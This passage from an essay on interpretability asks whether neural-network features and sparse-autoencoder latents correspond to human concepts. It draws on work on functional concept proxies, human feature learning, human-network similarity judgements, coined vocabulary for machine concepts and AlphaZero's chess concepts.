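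The word "represent" also has more than one sense. Freiesleben uses it in the sense that *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes this relational sense from a functional one, which applies to patterns of activity in networks and brains. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) doubts that ordinary networks represent anything in the scientific sense on the more demanding accounts, because nobody interprets their parts in the way that physicists interpret *m*. They might on less demanding accounts, but those risk making the standard trivial. If the demanding accounts are right, a latent would represent snouts in this sense only once a researcher had interpreted it that way, so the label would help make the latent a representation of snouts.

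### Functional concept proxies

What a component feature must do to count as a concept depends on what concepts do. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, deliberately starts from a modest account on which animals can have concepts too. A parrot called Alex, for example, could answer questions about whether two objects had the same colour or shape, even when he had never seen them before. On one account that Boge uses, even a simple concept belongs to a small system of concepts. Having a concept of a colour requires a concept of at least one contrasting colour, as well as concepts of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with either colour.

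Boge argues that neural networks develop something less than concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies. A proxy does everything a concept would do in a certain set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set. For instance, a network might label dogs correctly without having learned that being a dog has anything to do with legs, fur and ears. It could match a person on ordinary photographs but fail on a picture where only a dog's ears show above a wall.

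Breaking a model's representation of "dog" into features such as "animal", "fur" and "legs" assumes that the model connects dogs with those properties. A representation that is only a proxy for dogs may lack these connections. Even if the representation equals the sum of those features, that doesn't show that the network treats dogs as furry animals with legs. Researchers would also have to show that changing "fur" changes what the network does with "dog" in tasks where fur matters, such as predicting which animals shed hair.

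The definition of a proxy is very permissive. Boge says that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although the door's designers built it in, while networks develop their own. Claiming that a network has a proxy for "dog" is therefore informative only if we specify which tasks the proxy can handle.

Some of Boge's doubts about networks are also less convincing for current language models. He argues that concepts are flexible because people can keep connecting them to other concepts, and that training a network on a single objective is unlikely to produce this flexibility. Predicting text is a single objective, but it rewards a model for connecting dogs with fur, leads and vets. Boge expected that attributing real concepts to models would be easier to defend if they had several kinds of input.

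A model that can answer many kinds of questions about dogs might not have all the connections that make up the concept in one place. A researcher who decomposes the model may label one latent "dog", but that latent may be involved in only some of what the model can do with dogs. So a latent can be a mere proxy for a concept even if the whole model has the concept.

### Human features that depend on the whole

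Critics object that a "snout" feature that responds only to dogs' snouts already makes the distinction it is supposed to explain. Some features that people use seem similar.

*Representing properties locally* reports three experiments in which people answered questions such as "Does a pony have a mane?" Answering one question about a property can speed up the answer to a later question about the same property. If people have one general representation of manes, a question about a lion's mane should speed up the pony answer as much as a question about a horse's mane does. If they represent different kinds of mane separately, only the horse question should help, because a lion's mane looks different from a pony's. The results strongly supported separate representations. They also ruled out the explanation that the horse question helps only because horses are more like ponies overall.

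So people don't reuse a single "mane" feature for every animal that has a mane. But the result doesn't show that the feature for a horse's mane depends on the concept "horse", because the benefit carried over to ponies. People might have finer features than English has words for, such as one for long hair along the neck and another for a ruff around the face. A "snout" latent that responded to dogs, wolves and foxes but not pigs would be a similarly fine feature, and it wouldn't depend on the concept "dog". People may also have more general features for properties they learn about only through words, such as that lions have ribs.

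Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998), in *The development of features in object concepts*, make the stronger claim that learning a category can create the features people use to recognise its members. Their best evidence is a 1997 experiment by Schyns and Rodet with invented "Martian cells", which contained irregular blobs. Every X cell contained a particular blob, x, every Y cell contained another, y, and every XY cell contained x and y joined together. The other blobs were irrelevant to the categories.

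Two groups learned the same categories in different orders. Afterwards, each group could reliably sort all three kinds of cell. Schyns and Rodet then showed them new cells in which x and y were both present but not touching:

| Order of learning | How people sorted the new cells | Features they seem to have learned |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y, then XY | as XY | x and y |
| XY, then X, then Y | as X or Y | x, y and the joined shape |

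People who learned XY last treated it as a combination of two parts they already knew, while those who learned it first seem to have treated it as a single part.

Other experiments had similar results. Schyns and Murphy used lumpy "Martian rocks" that people at first divided into parts in very different ways. After learning to sort the rocks, people tended to outline the parts that distinguished the categories. Pevtzow and Goldstone used stick figures made of six lines. People found a set of three lines in a figure faster if that set had previously helped them sort the figures.

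People might instead have had all these features from the start and only learned which to pay attention to. Schyns and colleagues admit that this is hard to refute, because a feature that someone ignores completely has the same effect on behaviour as one they don't have. But they argue that people would need an implausible number of ready-made features. An outline with 20 bumps, for example, has 380 possible divisions, even counting only connected segments. Also, both groups in the cell experiment had to pay attention to x and y, so attention alone shouldn't have made them sort the new cells differently.

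Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, question what it means to say that people couldn't derive a learned feature from the ones they already had. Schyns and colleagues accept that every visual feature can be reduced to signals from the retina. They claim only that a learned feature is new at the level where people sort objects.

A feature can easily contain the category it is supposed to explain, as an example from Schyns and colleagues shows. A learner receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to sort the pairs by whether the two inputs are the same or different. No straight line on a graph of the four possible pairs separates the two categories. Schyns and colleagues add a third input, which is 1 whenever the first two are the same, and the problem becomes easy. They use this to show how good features simplify sorting, but the third input already gives the answer.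 Pointing to it doesn't explain how the learner sorts the pairs unless one also explains how the learner computes it.

A category can explain why a feature exists without playing any part in how the feature works. The second group may have learned the joined blob as a feature because they were learning XY, but they needn't decide that a cell is an XY before detecting the blob's shape. The same is true of a "snout" unit that a network builds from lines and curves because its trainers rewarded it for recognising dogs. The psychological evidence makes it more likely that features are specific to the categories they serve, but it doesn't show that circuits built from such features are circular.

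### How people and networks judge similarity

Someone who sees pictures of a lemon, a banana and a tennis ball will probably say that the ball is the odd one out. A network that relies on shape and colour might choose the banana. Researchers can find a network's choice by checking which two of its activations for the three pictures are most alike and taking the remaining picture as the odd one out. They can then count how often the network agrees with people, knowing that random choices would agree a third of the time.

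*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applies this test to many image networks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, classified its pictures better, but their choices weren't consistently more like people's. Networks trained on larger and more varied collections, or on pictures with text, agreed with people substantially more. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, but agreement was weak for sport and royalty, especially in the ImageNet models.

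In the same work, researchers trained a linear transformation of the activations to match people's choices. This substantially improved agreement on new pictures and on two other datasets in which people had arranged pictures by similarity. So part of the difference seems to come from how much weight a network gives each property, rather than from missing information. However, some of the agreement comes from the human choices used to train the transformation, so the result is weaker evidence about which concepts a network uses on its own.

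*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) examines the properties behind such judgements. People relied mainly on semantic properties, which concern what an object is, while the networks relied mainly on visual ones. Many of the networks' dimensions made sense to people and seemed to match human dimensions. Compared directly, though, they only approximated the human ones, and they were less consistent than one would expect if each stood for a single property.

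A label such as "animal" could hide this inconsistency if it is based only on the highest-scoring pictures. However, the finding that networks rely on visual properties comes from image networks and may not apply to language models.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) examines how people and language models balance compression against meaning. A person who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground may remember only that a big, scary dog was near some children. This loses detail but keeps what is most useful for later reasoning.

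Representing things with less information means losing some distinctions between them. Recording which of eight equally common breeds a dog belongs to takes three bits. If four of the breeds are large and four are small, recording only the dog's size takes one bit, but loses the difference between a Labrador and an Alsatian. Two systems could therefore agree on which animals are dogs but keep very different amounts of information about each one. They could also differ on which dogs they treat as typical. *From Tokens to Thoughts* acknowledges that its measures don't capture all aspects of human abstraction or reasoning. A difference between models and humans on these measures would show that they organise information differently, but wouldn't show that models lack concepts.

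Networks also use features that people don't. Freiesleben gives the example of a network that classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to see. He cites work by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that some of the features behind such errors are reliable in ordinary pictures. For example, a particular texture may be a very good sign of a sweater, although people rely on other cues. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He speculates that many more non-human than human concepts are useful for prediction alone.

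### New words for machine concepts

Any existing word for such a feature is likely to mislead. The label "sweater texture" uses the concept of a sweater, which the feature is supposed to explain. The label "wool" would be wrong if the feature responds to cotton sweaters but not to woollen carpets.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) treats interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines that have different concepts, and proposes coining new words. Some would be used to teach machines precise human concepts, and others would give people names for machine concepts. The new words should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

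Researchers tested one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes the responses more varied. These examples show that a new word can give people control over a model, but not that people can learn a concept only the model had, because length and variety are already familiar to people.

Boge worries that neural networks may sometimes succeed by using real patterns for which people have no concept. He calls such a network an "Actually Smart Hans", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. Researchers use the horse's name for networks that succeed by relying on misleading cues in their data. Boge suspects that scientific networks may be Actually Smart Hanses, which predict a great deal without helping scientists to understand it. One of his examples is AlphaFold2, which predicts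 the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its predictions were as accurate as experimental measurements in about two-thirds of the test cases.

The best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied AlphaZero, the chess program that learned by playing against itself without human supervision. The researchers looked for concepts in the network that seemed to go beyond what chess players already knew, then used positions illustrating each concept to teach four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving positions of this kind.

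Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), describes a general procedure that she also used for the chess study. Researchers decide what an explanation should achieve, locate a concept in the model, check that it affects the model's behaviour, and translate it into a form that people can understand. The check on behaviour corresponds to Freiesleben's functional condition. In the chess study, the concept was translated into chess positions, so nobody had to find a word for it first.

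Four players is a very small sample, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. Solving the positions also doesn't show that a player has learned exactly the concept AlphaZero uses, because a grandmaster might have found a different rule that gives the same moves in those positions.

If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, those concepts may have become human ones. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Smartphone" wasn't a human concept a century ago, but children now learn it. By this definition, a concept may be non-human only because nobody has learned it yet. The grandmasters' better play suggests that they could use the concepts, but it doesn't show that they could explain them.

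Teaching someone a concept is different from explaining it. A player who can recognise a good sacrifice may not know how AlphaZero detects one. Similarly, naming a latent with a coined word such as "snoutish" would avoid suggesting that it means "snout", but the researcher would still have to explain how the network computes the latent.

### The hypothesis that capable systems converge

New words would be less necessary if capable systems tended to develop the same concepts. According to Freiesleben, Olah and colleagues hold a version of this view, that certain tasks require a universal set of concepts. If people also need those concepts for the same tasks, networks that perform well should develop human concepts without anyone supplying them.

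Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument supports part of this view. The natural world contains regularities, which also appear in training data, and a network can generalise to new data only if it learns some of them. So two networks that generalise well from similar data have at least learned about the same world. Concluding that they share concepts also requires assuming that there is only one good way to capture the regularities. The sweater example suggests otherwise, because a network could use shape, pleats or texture, and each might work well on new photographs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't need that assumption, because they accept that networks often use concepts that aren't obvious to people and require only that people can understand them.

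Some evidence suggests that learned representations converge with human concepts. Freiesleben notes that the early layers of image networks contain edge detectors very similar to those engineers had designed. People also routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, often with excellent results. That success would be surprising if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its original data, but a feature can be useful for several tasks without matching a human concept.

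The odd-one-out results fit a weaker version of the hypothesis. Scaling up the ImageNet networks didn't consistently make their choices more like people's, which suggests that better performance isn't enough to produce human concepts. More varied data helped, and so did text. Text may have helped because it gives the network another description of the same world, or because people wrote it using their own categories. In the second case, the network would have learned human concepts from people instead of arriving at them independently.

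Freiesleben and König (2023) argue in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate, which training doesn't normally require a network to do. They add that a simple classification task may have shortcuts that make abstract concepts unnecessary. These are good reasons to doubt that an image classifier will develop human concepts, but weaker reasons to doubt that a language model will, since it has to predict what people write.

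In her thesis, Schut tested language models across languages, using a method that translates the activation at each layer into the word it most closely matches. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the nouns for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English inside the model, but other kinds of word did not. Models trained on a less diverse mix of languages relied more on English.

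This suggests that a model can share some representations across several languages. But their apparent form depends on the training data, which counts against the idea that all capable models develop representations of the same form. The method can only show words in the model's vocabulary, so a representation that belongs to no language could still appear as English because English was the closest match.

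AlphaZero is in some ways a better test, because it didn't learn from human games or commentary. Researchers found concepts in it that people don't have, which suggests that strong play doesn't require exactly the human ones. Yet grandmasters seem to have learned from these concepts. This is better evidence that people can learn some machine concepts than that they already share them.

### Which arguments the differences weaken

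If models' concepts differ from ours, critics can't assume that arguments about human concepts apply to models. For example, Fodor's point that most words have no plausible definition matters less if a network has only a proxy for "dog", because the proxy might well be a fixed combination of shapes and textures. Similarly, the experiment on manes doesn't show that a network's "snout" latent is specific to dogs. Researchers have to test the latent to find out.

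The same differences make it harder to justify human labels. People associate the word "snout" with the front of an animal's face, a nose, and smelling. A latent that responds to a certain texture might be labeled "snout" but have none of these connections. A reader who sees the label will assume them anyway, and may think the decomposition explains more than it does.

Inaccurate labels matter more when a decomposition uses concepts supplied by people. Such a decomposition describes the model's concept as a combination of human ones, so it explains little if the model uses something else. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the human concepts.

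The labels also matter more for decompositions within a single layer, though researchers can test an SAE's latents and rename them. Without labels, "dog" is a sum of directions. Coined labels would make the claim more accurate, but a sum of them explains nothing to someone who hasn't learned what they mean.

How much a circuit explanation relies on human labels depends on how far down it goes. An attribution graph that starts from features labelled "Dallas" and "Texas" relies on those labels about as heavily as an SAE does. A circuit traced down to the pixels relies on labels much less, because anyone who doubts the label "curve" can look at how the weights combine the lines. An advantage of such a circuit is that the network's concept needn't have a definition people would recognise.

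Weight decompositions vary in the same way. The label "forms of 'to be'" could misdescribe its piece, but differences between human and machine concepts hardly affect the pieces that increase attention to recent words.

People who think decomposition explains concepts therefore have to be more careful about which concept they have explained. Freiesleben mentions a network that learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that traced the network's answers to patches of white could do quite well by Cummins's measures, because a white-patch detector is much simpler than a wolf detector and different in kind. It could also be a correct and complete account of how the network sorts the photographs, but it wouldn't explain the concept "wolf", because the network doesn't have that concept.

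Critics who think that decomposition presupposes the concept lose some of their support from human psychology, but they have a stronger case against the labels. The label "snout" may describe how people see the pictures better than it describes what the network uses. Answering this objection requires testing the particular latent, for example by checking whether it still responds to a snout with an unusual texture.

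The difference between learned representations and human concepts matters least to people who want to explain a concept through parts that represent nothing, because they don't need human concepts for the parts. They still need one for what the parts represent together. A list of weights and additions could explain exactly when a network answers "wolf", but someone would have to compare those answers with real wolves to discover that the network was detecting snow.
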